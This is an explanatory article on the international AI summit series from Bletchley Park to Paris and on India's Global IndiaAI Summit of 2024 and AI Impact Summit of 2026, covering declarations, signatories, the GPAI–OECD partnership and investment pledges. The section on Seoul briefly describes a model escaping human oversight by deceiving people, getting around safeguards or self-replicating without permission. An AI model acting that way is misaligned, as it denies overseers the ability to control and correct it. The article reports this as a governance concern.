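# The Global IndiaAI Summit of 2024 and India's AI Impact Summit of 2026

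## The international AI summits from Bletchley to Paris

India has hosted several international meetings on artificial intelligence in New Delhi, including the Global IndiaAI Summit, which its IT ministry ran on 3 and 4 July 2024, and the AI Impact Summit of February 2026. Only the AI Impact Summit belongs to the series of intergovernmental summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and continued in Seoul in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025.

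Each of those three summits produced at least one joint text from governments. None of the texts is binding. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a survey by Chinese and international experts, classes the results of all three summits as voluntary. The texts show which governments were prepared to agree in public and what they agreed on, and both changed a good deal between Bletchley and Paris. By the time India took over the series, its subject had widened from the dangers of the most advanced AI to investment, jobs, energy and access for poorer countries.

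### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain called the first summit in a year of public alarm about AI. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, the same month and argued that the UK could lead an international meeting, as Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman recount in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). Sunak announced the summit in June. Hawks in his party opposed inviting China, but his team thought an agreement without China would mean far less. A Chinese delegation attended.

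Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on the opening day, 1 November. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the United States, China and India among them, and New Zealand joined almost a year later. Brazil, Chile, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda also took part. The Global South, the term summit texts and speakers use for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania, therefore had a small presence from the start.

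The main subject was frontier AI, which the declaration defined as general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. It also covered narrower systems with comparable harmful capabilities. The standard rises as models improve, so a model at the frontier in 2023 is well behind it now. The governments worried about deliberate misuse and about loss of control, where a system does not act as people intend. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and wrote of the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

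The Bletchley Declaration affirms that developers of frontier AI have a particularly strong responsibility for its safety, which they should meet through testing and evaluation. It encourages companies to be open about their plans to measure and limit harmful capabilities. The signatory governments took on the work of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and writing risk-based policies at home, which could differ from country to country, but they set no thresholds or deadlines. The declaration also covers the digital divide, the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and helping developing countries build their own AI capacity, all of which later summits emphasized much more.

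A smaller group met on the second day to discuss the testing of new models. The chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK, the US and the EU, together with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral AI. India and China did not attend. Britain also launched an AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind, to test advanced models. In a statement to the UK Parliament, ministers said the summit had also resulted in a scientific report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

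### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and the UK co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders met by video on the first day, and ministers met separately on the second. Governments produced three texts with different lists of signatories, which appear in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), and the differences matter for India.

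Ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, which was the leaders' text, and its annex on safety science. India and China signed neither. Ritchie and colleagues write that China refrained from signing, but the same ten countries took part in the testing session at Bletchley, so the hosts may have limited the leaders' text to that group. That seems the likelier explanation for India, because it signed the wider Seoul Ministerial Statement the next day, along with 26 other countries and the EU. China did not, although its representatives attended in person and joined the discussions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

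The ministerial statement is more specific about the dangers of AI than anything agreed at Bletchley. Ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it gave non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or if it could escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting around its safeguards or replicating itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. India endorsed the statement six weeks before the Global IndiaAI Summit opened.

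The statement also had parts on innovation and inclusivity. On innovation, ministers promised to make AI resources easier for small firms, start-ups and universities to access, and encouraged low-power chips and cleaner data centres. On inclusivity, they called for fair sharing of AI's benefits, AI education and joint research with developing countries. The leaders had set this pattern a day earlier, when they called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". So the series had broadened beyond safety by May 2024, and Britain, which had started it to deal with frontier risks, co-chaired the meeting. Safety was still the most detailed of the three parts, and the only one with work to finish by the next summit.

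The firmest promises in Seoul came from companies. Sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, among them OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft from the US, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai from China. No Indian company was on the original list. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* sets out how the scheme was to work:

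- each company publishes a framework for measuring the risks of its frontier models;
- the framework defines the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, with advice from home governments and others where appropriate;
- if safeguards cannot keep a model below that level, the company will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The companies therefore largely set their own limits. Bengio welcomed the commitments but said that regulation would have to accompany them. The update to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more organisations had signed by 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit.

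Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) also reported an agreement at Seoul to launch a network of government safety institutes. The official wording in the annex is softer. The leaders expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network" and listed steps that its members might take, such as sharing information about models, monitoring safety incidents and building tests together. The US government launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024.

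### Paris, February 2025

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit. The name predates Donald Trump's return to office, though many people read the change from "safety" to "action" as a sign of the new political mood that followed it. The leaders in Seoul were already looking forward to an "AI Action Summit" in May 2024, six months before the US election, and the title of the Seoul summit had also dropped "safety".

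President Emmanuel Macron of France and Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India co-chaired the summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was a much bigger and looser event than Bletchley, with more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, and with science days and a cultural weekend beforehand. The Embassy of India in Paris (2025) gave five themes for the discussions:

- access to AI infrastructure, to ensure inclusion;
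- the responsible use of AI;
- AI for the public interest;
- more diverse and sustainable AI;
- safe and trusted governance of AI.

Investment took up a good part of the two days. Macron announced nearly €110 billion of private investment in French AI, and the European Commission announced a €200 billion programme for Europe.

The joint text was the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. In the version on which this account relies, published by the Canadian Prime Minister's office, the first of six priorities is to make AI more accessible to reduce digital divides. The second covers safety, along with openness, inclusion, transparency, ethics, security and trust. The other four are innovation without market concentration, the future of work, sustainability, and international cooperation on governance. Signatories welcomed a new platform for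 public-interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use and a network of observatories to track AI's effects on jobs. They also reaffirmed their commitment to a United Nations scientific panel and global dialogue on AI.

On safety, the signatories praised Bletchley and Seoul, noted the voluntary commitments made there and promised to keep addressing risks to the integrity of information. They did not take up the thresholds for severe risk that ministers had meant to prepare for Paris, and they asked nothing specific of AI companies. This disappointed many of the groups that had welcomed Bletchley. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity", according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

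The published list of signatories to the Paris statement includes 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Other counts are slightly higher, perhaps because the French presidency allowed countries to sign after the event. It was the first summit statement since Bletchley that both India and China signed. The US and the UK, which had signed all the earlier ones, did not sign.

| Text | Signatories | India | China | US | UK |
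|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Yes | Yes | No | No |

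In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a British government spokesperson said the government agreed with much of the text but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on the harder questions of national security. A minister, Twycross (2025), gave the same two reasons in a letter to a member of the House of Lords five months later, and pointed out that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that the prime minister's spokesperson had also given a more general reason, which was that Britain would sign only what was in its national interest.

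Washington gave no reason for its refusal, the Law Gazette noted, so any account of the American motive rests on Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. Vance said his subject was AI opportunity, not AI safety, for which the first summit had been named, as Nover reported in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also attacked partnerships with cheap suppliers from authoritarian states, which he said meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", as quoted by DW. An expert comment in the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* suggested that the call for "inclusive" AI may itself have looked like ideological bias to the Trump administration, which is a reasonable guess. The available evidence suggests that Britain wanted more on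 security and governance than the statement offered, while the US wanted less international governance.

India co-chaired the Paris summit and also helped lead a working group on AI governance. Abhishek Singh of India's IT ministry and the French diplomat Henri Verdier led the group, which included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. It met for seven months, so it began at about the time of the Global IndiaAI Summit. In their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Singh and Verdier describe the group's aim as finding points of consensus and mapping the field, from technical standards to safety frameworks. The work was preparatory, and it is hard to tell how much of it reached the leaders' statement.

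Modi gave the opening address, and the full text is on PMIndia, the website of the prime minister's office. He began with an example of bias. An AI app can explain a medical report in plain language, but if asked to draw someone writing with their left hand, it will probably draw a right-handed writer, because right-handed writers dominate its training data. On governance, he went further than the Bletchley and Seoul texts. He said governance has to do more than manage "risks and rivalries" and should also encourage innovation and secure "access to all, especially in the Global South", where computing power, talent, data and money are scarcest.

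Modi's remedies were open-source systems, unbiased datasets and applications rooted in local conditions. He offered two Indian programmes as models: the digital public infrastructure, a set of shared online systems built at low cost for 1.4 billion people, and a scheme that gives start-ups and researchers affordable computing power. He named cybersecurity, disinformation, deepfakes and job losses as risks. He addressed the fear of machines more intelligent than people only briefly, near the end, answering that no one but humans holds the key to humanity's future. The UN secretary-general made a similar case for access at the same summit, warning in a speech published by the United Nations of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots". Modi also announced that India would host the next summit.

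## The July 2024 summit and how India came to host in 2026

Seven months before Modi made that announcement in Paris, India's IT ministry held the Global IndiaAI Summit at Bharat Mandapam, the New Delhi convention centre where the AI Impact Summit later took place. Many of the same people organised both events, but there is little evidence that India hosted in 2026 because of the 2024 summit.

### A GPAI meeting with twelve side events

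India organised the July 2024 summit around a ministerial meeting of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental body that brings policymakers together with AI experts. France and Canada announced GPAI in 2019, and it started work in 2020 with a secretariat at the OECD, the Paris-based organisation of mostly rich economies (OECD, 2024). China is not a member of GPAI. India chaired GPAI in 2024 and proposed an extra ministerial meeting for July because Serbia was due to chair the regular one at the end of the year.

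GPAI's executive council met behind closed doors on the morning of 3 July, and its ministers met that afternoon. The IT ministry ran twelve other sessions over the two days. IndiaAI (2024), the government body in charge of India's national AI programme, lists these as "side events" in its schedule. About 2,000 people attended the side events and more than 10,000 followed online, according to GPAI's official report on the event. Sixteen start-ups showed their products.

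Most of the side events were about India's own plans. The cabinet had approved the national programme, the IndiaAI Mission, in March 2024, with a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion) over five years. Each of the mission's seven pillars had a session.

| Pillar of the IndiaAI Mission | Subject of its session in July 2024 |
|---|---|
| Computing capacity | Affordable computing for start-ups and researchers |
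| Foundation models | Language models for India's many languages |
| Datasets | Sharing data while protecting privacy and sovereignty |
| Applications | Case studies, and gaps in development and deployment |
| Skills | Demand for AI skills, and how to train people |
| Start-up finance | Helping Indian AI companies to grow |
| Safe and trusted AI | Ethical guidelines, accountability and international cooperation |

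The other five sessions covered health, agriculture, AI skills for civil servants, collaboration through GPAI, and the Global South.

Computing was the mission's biggest expense. Abhishek Singh of the IT ministry told the start-up session that almost ₹5,000 crore would go towards more than 10,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. Sambit Sahu of Krutrim, an Indian AI company, warned that large language models would need more than that. Sunil Gupta, who runs the data-centre company Yotta, thought most funded start-ups could afford a GPU at $2.50 an hour, but that students, researchers and younger companies might need subsidies. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) records that the government had lined up more than 18,000 GPUs from cloud providers by the end of January 2025. The government also announced an AI safety institute under the mission's safety pillar. The computing scheme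 was less than a year old when Modi promoted it in Paris.

### Safety, collaboration and the Global South

The official report paraphrases each speaker in a paragraph or so, and the editing is rough. The introductions to the sessions on computing, safety and collaborative AI list nearly the same topics, including India's PARAM supercomputers. The paragraphs on individual speakers are a better guide than these introductions to what people discussed.

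S. Krishnan, the most senior civil servant in the IT ministry, gave the keynote at the session on safety, trust and governance. He called for a "techno-legal framework", in which technical safeguards support the law, and thought there were lessons in nuclear disarmament and space exploration. He expected job losses from AI to happen mainly in Western countries, while Indians could find better-paid work adapting AI and building applications.

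Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, was more concerned with whether AI systems work for everyone who uses them. Bias is hard to define in a country with so many languages and cultures, and explanations of AI decisions have to make sense to rural people with little schooling. He also pointed out that a system with 80% accuracy may do better on some kinds of cases than others, so uses such as health care need stronger guarantees. He wanted separate rules for each sector, stricter in some than in others.

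Urvashi Aneja, the founder of the research group Digital Futures Lab, suggested that developers could publish data cards describing their AI products to users, much as nutrition labels describe food. She said health start-ups should work towards goals that public institutions set, instead of choosing their own uses for AI. She also argued that regulation can help innovation by creating a market for useful products, as it did for electric vehicles.

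Sharad Sharma of iSPIRT, an Indian technology think tank, worried about dependence on foreign technology and said India risked becoming a "digital colony" without strategic autonomy in AI. He said the digital public infrastructure that Modi later held up as a model in Paris could not provide that autonomy by itself. He proposed protecting parts of the domestic market and funding research well before it has commercial uses.

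These speakers mostly used "safety" to mean that AI systems should be fair, reliable and accountable in Indian conditions. India had endorsed the Seoul plan to set thresholds for severe risks, but the published summaries do not mention it.

The session on collaborative AI had a more specific task. According to the programme, participants were to identify "institutional mechanisms" through which GPAI could spread AI resources more widely. They gave several accounts of what stood in the way:

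- Sushil Pal of the IT ministry said developing countries should get involved in AI standards early, because they had joined the work on internet standards too late.
- Anirudh Suri, an investor, argued that countries need competitive AI industries to win a place in governance talks. He listed computing power, research, talent, ownership of data and support for entrepreneurs as the building blocks.
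- Mathieu Marcotte of CEIMIA, GPAI's expert centre in Montreal, blamed a lack of political will and too little support for developing countries. In his view many solutions already had agreement but nobody carried them out.
- Rudra Chaudhuri of the think tank Carnegie India did not accept that the agenda was settled, and suggested the safety institutes as a model for shaping it together.

Marcotte's complaint applies to the session itself. The official list of outcomes includes the session but no mechanism that came out of it.

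Officials and diplomats from Brazil, Cuba, Malaysia, Morocco, Namibia, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa and Sri Lanka joined India at the Global South roundtable on 4 July. Several spoke about unequal access to technology and the need for more cooperation. The organisers had also suggested a new multilateral organisation to give the Global South a voice on AI. Namibia supported the idea, while Morocco preferred a global body, arguing that the problems of deploying AI are not confined to poorer countries. The official report records no decision.

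Also at the roundtable, Mahaveer Singhvi, a joint secretary in India's foreign ministry, said more than 119 countries had not taken part in any global discussion on AI. The report gives no source for the figure, and it cannot be literally true. The UN General Assembly had adopted its first resolution on AI by consensus in March 2024, with 125 countries co-sponsoring it, according to MP-IDSA's *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, an analysis from an Indian defence institute. The UN has 193 members, so at most 68 did not co-sponsor it. Singhvi may have been counting only smaller forums such as GPAI, the G7 and the Bletchley and Seoul summits. In that case his point about exclusion is reasonable, but it applies only to forums with selective membership.

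### GPAI joins the OECD's work on AI

GPAI and the OECD announced an "integrated partnership" on AI, the main diplomatic result of the two days. The partnership would keep the GPAI name and bring together the members of both organisations, 44 countries in all. Jerry Sheehan, the OECD's director for science and technology, told the session on collaborative AI that 38 of them belonged to the OECD and six did not. India is one of the six. The merger also combined about 250 GPAI experts with the 400 to 500 who worked with the OECD.

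The reasons were partly administrative. The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023, and talks on a new one failed that year. Members extended the arrangement by six months, to 30 June 2024, and formed a working group to find a permanent solution. The group proposed that GPAI either keep its structure and move its secretariat out of the OECD, or join forces with the OECD. On 7 March, the executive council chose to join forces. GPAI (2024) set out this history in a concept note sent to ministers on 26 June.

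Ministers had until 28 June to comment on the note, and silence would count as approval. The meeting in New Delhi opened five days later. The Indian government's Press Information Bureau gave a different account in *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council* (2024), writing that members reached consensus "after extensive discussions and deliberations" and that the result underscored India's leadership in the global debate on AI. India chaired GPAI during the final months of negotiation, so it deserves some of the credit, but members had settled the substance before the ministers met, and the summit was mainly where they announced it.

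For India, the important promise was that all members would take part on an "equal footing". The concept note defines this as no distinctions or disparities between members in any part of how the partnership operates, including decisions, the work programme and the admission of new members. The OECD was also arranging to make citizens of every member country eligible for secretariat jobs. In June, GPAI added more detail on equal footing at one member's request, which suggests that at least one government wanted firmer assurances.

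Other parts of the note favour the OECD. The secretariat stays there, and the partnership follows the OECD's rules of procedure, including those on budgeting. New members must accept the values in the OECD's recommendation on AI. Members decide by consensus, so the 38 OECD countries cannot outvote the other six. However, any member can block a new one, which matters because the partnership said it wanted more low- and middle-income countries.

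The merger also fits poorly with the promise GPAI's ministers made at their previous meeting, in New Delhi in 2023, to strengthen GPAI's "unique and independent identity". The ministers' *2024 GPAI New Delhi Declaration* (GPAI, 2024), from July 2024, refers to that promise in paragraph 6 and announces the partnership with the OECD in paragraph 9. GPAI kept its name, its ministerial council and its three expert centres. It had never been fully independent, since the OECD had hosted its secretariat from the start. But in March 2024 its members turned down the option of moving the secretariat elsewhere. It is hard to see how that strengthened GPAI's independent identity, though it may have been the sensible choice, since the hosting arrangement was about to expire.

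### The link between the two summits

Several of the same officials appeared at events for both summits. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, spoke at the opening of the Global IndiaAI Summit in July 2024, along with Krishnan, Abhishek Singh and the junior minister Jitin Prasada. Vaishnaw, Krishnan and Singh attended the launch of the AI Impact Summit's logo in September 2025, according to Digital India's *Government of India Unveils the Logo and Key Flagship Initiatives* (2025). Vaishnaw, Prasada and Krishnan held the closing press conference on 20 February 2026, according to Digital India's *Nationwide Momentum in Chip Design as India Prepares Workforce for AI Age* (2026).

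The ministry's GPAI staff seem to have worked on the 2026 summit too. *AI Impact Summit 2026*, a page by the Embassy of India in Manila, listed two email addresses for questions about the event, and both belonged to fellows of the ministry's GPAI team. This is a small detail, but better evidence of shared preparation than the presence of ministers, who would have attended in any case.

At least three speakers from 2024 went on to chair working groups for the AI Impact Summit, which had seven groups, one for each of its themes:

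- **Balaraman Ravindran** chaired the group on safe and trusted AI, according to his own centre's page, CeRAI's *IndiaAI Impact Summit 2026*. Nidhi Singh and Ravindran (2026), in *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?*, a Carnegie India podcast, use the title of co-chair.
- **T. G. Sitharam** spoke on AI education in 2024 as head of India's council for technical education. He chaired the human capital group, as the government confirmed in Press Information Bureau's *Guwahati to Host Human Capital Working Group Meeting* (2026).
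- **Debjani Ghosh** spoke in 2024 as president of the software industry association NASSCOM. By 2026 she was a fellow at the government think tank NITI Aayog, and IndiaAI's *AI for Economic Growth & Social Good* names her as India's co-chair of the group on that subject.

*India AI Impact Summit 2026*, an online reference page, lists the other four Indian chairs as the government's principal scientific adviser and three heads of ministries or departments. Ravindran, Sitharam and Ghosh were also obvious choices because of the positions they had held. Their appointments show that the ministry went back to people it knew, as most organisers would.

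The two summits were also described in similar language. In 2024 Vaishnaw spoke of democratising AI and making it accessible to all. Shortly before the 2026 summit, Krishnan said its central objective was "to advance the democratisation of technology, particularly AI", as quoted by LexisNexis. India's national AI strategy of 2018 already had the slogan "AI for All", as MP-IDSA points out. Both summits drew on this older policy and on the same programme, the IndiaAI Mission. The government's background paper, Press Information Bureau's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), credits the mission with shaping the 2026 summit's core themes.

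The 2024 GPAI declaration refers to the summit series most directly in paragraph 17, where ministers said the new partnership should promote "synergies" with other AI initiatives. They named the Bletchley and Seoul summits, the upcoming summit in France, the G7, the G20 and the Council of Europe. The declaration does not mention a later summit in India, and the only future GPAI meeting it mentions is one in Serbia.

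India got the 2026 summit by offering to host it. In his closing speech in Paris on 11 February 2025, Modi said India "would be happy to host the next Summit" to build on the Paris summit's momentum, according to the text on PMIndia. Macron's office confirmed the same day that India would host next, according to an agency report on NDTV, *India To Host Next AI Summit* (2025). Modi made the offer as co-chair of the Paris summit, which explains India's selection much more simply than the GPAI meeting of July 2024 does.

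He did mention GPAI just before he made the offer, saying it should become "truly global in nature" and do more to include the Global South and its priorities, so he may have seen the two as connected. It is also plausible that chairing GPAI helped India become co-chair in Paris, and so indirectly helped it become host, but there is no direct evidence for this.

No official statement or independent analysis appears to credit the Global IndiaAI Summit with bringing the 2026 summit to India. MP-IDSA discusses GPAI, but presents the AI Impact Summit as the successor to Bletchley, Seoul and Paris, and as a continuation of India's role as co-chair. *India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2025), from the Indian embassy in São Tomé, similarly traces the event to Modi's announcement in France. Its examples of earlier forums include the Global AI Summit on Africa but not the summit in New Delhi. The government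 also promoted the 2026 event as the first global AI summit in the Global South, which implies that it did not count the Global IndiaAI Summit as one.

The 2024 summit gave the ministry experience of running an international AI meeting, a group of speakers it could invite again and an early test of its themes, but there is no sign that it won India the right to host in 2026.

India first planned to hold the summit in 2025. Modi gave no date in his speech, but Krishnan told reporters in Paris that it would take place "later this year", as quoted by Odisha Bytes. By the end of July the government had moved it to February 2026, according to Suri (2025), in *India to Host AI Impact Summit 2026*. In September Vaishnaw gave the dates as 19 and 20 February, as reported in ETV Bharat's *New Delhi To Host India-AI Impact Summit In February 2026* (2025). By January 2026 the programme had grown to run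 from 16 to 20 February, with an exhibition expected to have more than 300 exhibitors and a plenary for leaders on the 19th. GPAI's council was to meet on the last day, as one item in a much larger Indian programme, whereas in July 2024 India had arranged its own sessions around a GPAI meeting.

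## The case for a summit about impact and inclusion

India's case for changing the subject of the summits begins with the fact that very few countries build frontier AI. The others will mostly use models from American and Chinese companies, and their most pressing problems are a lack of computing power, data, skills and models that work in their own languages. The organisers argued that the early summits had neglected these countries, and that a forum has to deal with their problems before it can get their consent.

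### The organisers' argument

Even critics of the summit accept that AI development is concentrated in a few countries. Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* (2026) says only the US and China can develop frontier models. According to Nolan's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), the two countries control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

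In Swissnex's *Looking Forward to Advancing New Delhi Summit Commitments with Switzerland*, Abhishek Singh, who ran the IndiaAI Mission and was one of the summit's lead organisers, said that the English Wikipedia has more than 7 million articles, while the Hindi one has 150,000 to 200,000 and some Indian languages have only a few thousand. Developers train language models on such text, so the models have much less to learn from in those languages. India's Bhashini project asked native speakers to contribute language data, and Singh thinks countries in Africa and Southeast Asia could do the same.

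Practical experience is also scarce. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, describe AI projects that succeed as trials but never spread, because countries with similar problems have no systematic way to learn from each other. They argue that getting AI to the people who need it is a legitimate basis for international cooperation and should not have to wait until safety questions are answered. They also want developing countries to help write the rules, because rules shaped only by the leading developers could entrench those developers' position.

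Some AI safety researchers agree that their field neglected the Global South. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, an AI governance organisation, told Transformer that AI safety "historically has not done a good job" of bringing the Global South into the conversation. Rachel Adams, the founder of the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, similarly said that the field had neglected the region's expertise and realities. The earlier summits mostly support this criticism. Several developing countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, but the ten countries that signed the Seoul Declaration were all rich.

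But Iliadis and Adams wanted more countries to take part in safety work, which is no reason to spend less time on safety. Adams and several partners planned to launch a Global South research network on AI safety at the summit. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) reports that 15 research institutions launched a Global South Network for Trustworthy AI there, which is probably the same project.

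Abhishek Singh went further, telling Transformer that the "conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park". He said the safety of frontier models was still under discussion, but that "over the last two years, the worst has not come true". That claim is the weakest part of the case, because models had become much more capable in those two years, and Anthropic and OpenAI had warned shortly before the summit that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest ones. But the argument for inclusion does not depend on that claim, since a government can take those risks seriously and still want a forum to discuss how its hospitals and schools can use AI.

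At the opening ceremony on 19 February, Vaishnaw called for making technology accessible to all, as he had in 2024, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026). He also called for collective solutions to AI's risks. Modi made inclusivity a central theme of his address, according to DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026). After the summit, he highlighted three ideas that India had put forward, which IANS's *PM Modi highlights success of AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) lists as "sovereignty over data, inclusion by design, and accountability by default".

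India also had a commercial interest. Singh told Transformer that the summit had three goals: using AI to empower people and promote innovation, widening access to computing power, datasets and algorithms, and "projecting India as the service provider for AI for the whole world". Vaishnaw similarly called India a "trusted AI partner" for the Global South in an interview carried by Fortune's *India cobbles together 200 billion plus for data center investment* (2026). Indian companies stand to gain customers if poorer countries adopt AI faster, which helps to explain why India made the argument but does not make it wrong.

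### The summit and its investment pledges

The AI Impact Summit ran from 16 to 21 February 2026, a day longer than planned. About 600,000 people attended in person, according to the government figures in FinTech BizNews' *Rs440Bn To Be Invested Across AI Value Chain* (2026), and more than 100 countries and 20 international organisations sent delegations. Fathom's *The Biggest AI Summit Yet*, a participant's account, instead gives more than 250,000 registered attendees. The higher number probably includes everyone who visited the exhibition, which had over 850 exhibitors. More than 20 heads of state or government came. Singh told Swissnex that the organisers had held about 600 preparatory events, some 500 of them in India.

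The organisers arranged the programme under three guiding principles, or "sutras": People, Planet and Progress. Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) explains that People stood for AI that protects rights and improves access to services, Planet for saving energy and resources, and Progress for wider economic and technological development. Seven working groups, the "chakras", were to turn these principles into policies and projects:

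- Human Capital, on AI skills and help for workers whose jobs change;
- Inclusion for Social Empowerment, on AI that serves diverse communities;
- Safe and Trusted AI, on transparency, accountability and shared safeguards;
- Science, on AI in research and collaboration between countries;
- Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency, on AI that uses fewer resources;
- Democratizing AI Resources, on access to computing power, data and infrastructure;
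- AI for Economic Development and Social Good, on spreading useful applications.

Investment was the most visible result, but officials gave several totals. On 17 February the Press Information Bureau reported that Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion to flow into Indian AI over the next two years. Three days later he spoke of over $250 billion in pledges for infrastructure and about $20 billion for venture capital and deep tech (Lokmat Times, *AI Summit has attracted $250 bn investment for infrastructure*, 2026). Reports of $270 billion add those two figures. The government's summary of 2 March went back to "over USD 200 billion" without explaining the difference.

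Two Indian conglomerates account for most of the money. Reliance pledged $110 billion over seven years and Adani pledged $100 billion by 2035. If they spend evenly, only about $50 billion of their combined $210 billion will arrive in the two years Vaishnaw mentioned. Some of the foreign pledges also predated the summit. Google announced its $15 billion AI hub in October 2025, and Microsoft announced $17.5 billion for India two months later.

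Most of these pledges would expand computing power in India, which would help other developing countries only indirectly. India's scheme for sharing computing power is more relevant to them. Private companies buy the chips and the government subsidises the users, who pay less than ₹100 (a little over a dollar) an hour. The scheme had over 38,000 GPUs by the time of the summit, more than double the number a year earlier. Singh told Swissnex that a working group had proposed a similar platform for the Global South, but that the platform would need money from bodies such as the World Bank. He hoped to have a framework ready for the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

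### The 2026 Delhi declaration

The non-binding 2026 Delhi declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) has a short passage on each of the seven themes, and each passage mentions at least one voluntary initiative from the working groups. In six of the seven, signatories "take note" of an initiative, a diplomatic phrase that acknowledges something without endorsing it. The table compares this wording with the support that the government reported on 2 March.

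| Theme | Voluntary initiative | Wording in the declaration | Reported support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | "take note" | 22 countries and institutions |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons | "take note" | Over 80 examples from more than 30 countries |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, with a guidance note | "recognize the development" | 22 countries |
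| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | "take note" | 19 countries |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge | "take note of the development" | None listed under this name |
| Human capital | Principles for reskilling, and a workforce playbook | "take note" | 23 countries for the principles |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles for resilient and efficient AI, and an infrastructure playbook | The principles "would guide us"; "take note" of the playbook | Over 20 countries for the principles |

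The passage on democratizing resources comes closest to the organisers' main argument. Signatories recognise the importance of making AI resources more affordable, so that all countries can develop and use AI, and the charter is meant to promote access and locally relevant innovation. On economic growth, they favour open-source applications "where appropriate", and on science, they want to remove barriers to research infrastructure. The passage on social empowerment covers access to knowledge and services, and the one on human capital covers schools, vocational training and public officials.

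On security, signatories support voluntary measures by industry, technical solutions and policies that enable innovation. The text never uses the words "safety" or "risk". The Trusted AI Commons is meant to collect tools, benchmarks and good practice that any country can adapt. The wording is firmest on energy, where signatories recognise that the voluntary principles will guide them towards efficient systems.

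The Global AI Impact Commons is an online collection of AI projects, all described in the same format, with their results and the money, staff and technology they needed. One entry covers Adalat AI, which Indian courts use. According to the entry, many African countries share India's common-law tradition, and Adalat AI is now running pilots in Africa. Carnegie India helped to build the collection and its essays are favourable, but they also recommend adding projects that failed. Including these would make the collection considerably more useful to a government deciding what to buy.

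The words "inclusion" and "inclusive" appear nowhere in the declaration, which is surprising for a summit about inclusion. The summit had a working group on "Inclusion for Social Empowerment", but the corresponding passage in the declaration is on "Access for Social Empowerment". DGA Group also noticed that "inclusivity" was missing and thought outside pressure had softened parts of the declaration. American objections are a plausible reason, since the same language may have put the United States off the Paris statement, but there is no direct evidence. The declaration does not mention languages either.

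Governments had settled the declaration's wording before they arrived at the summit. A draft dated 10 February, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is almost identical to the final version.

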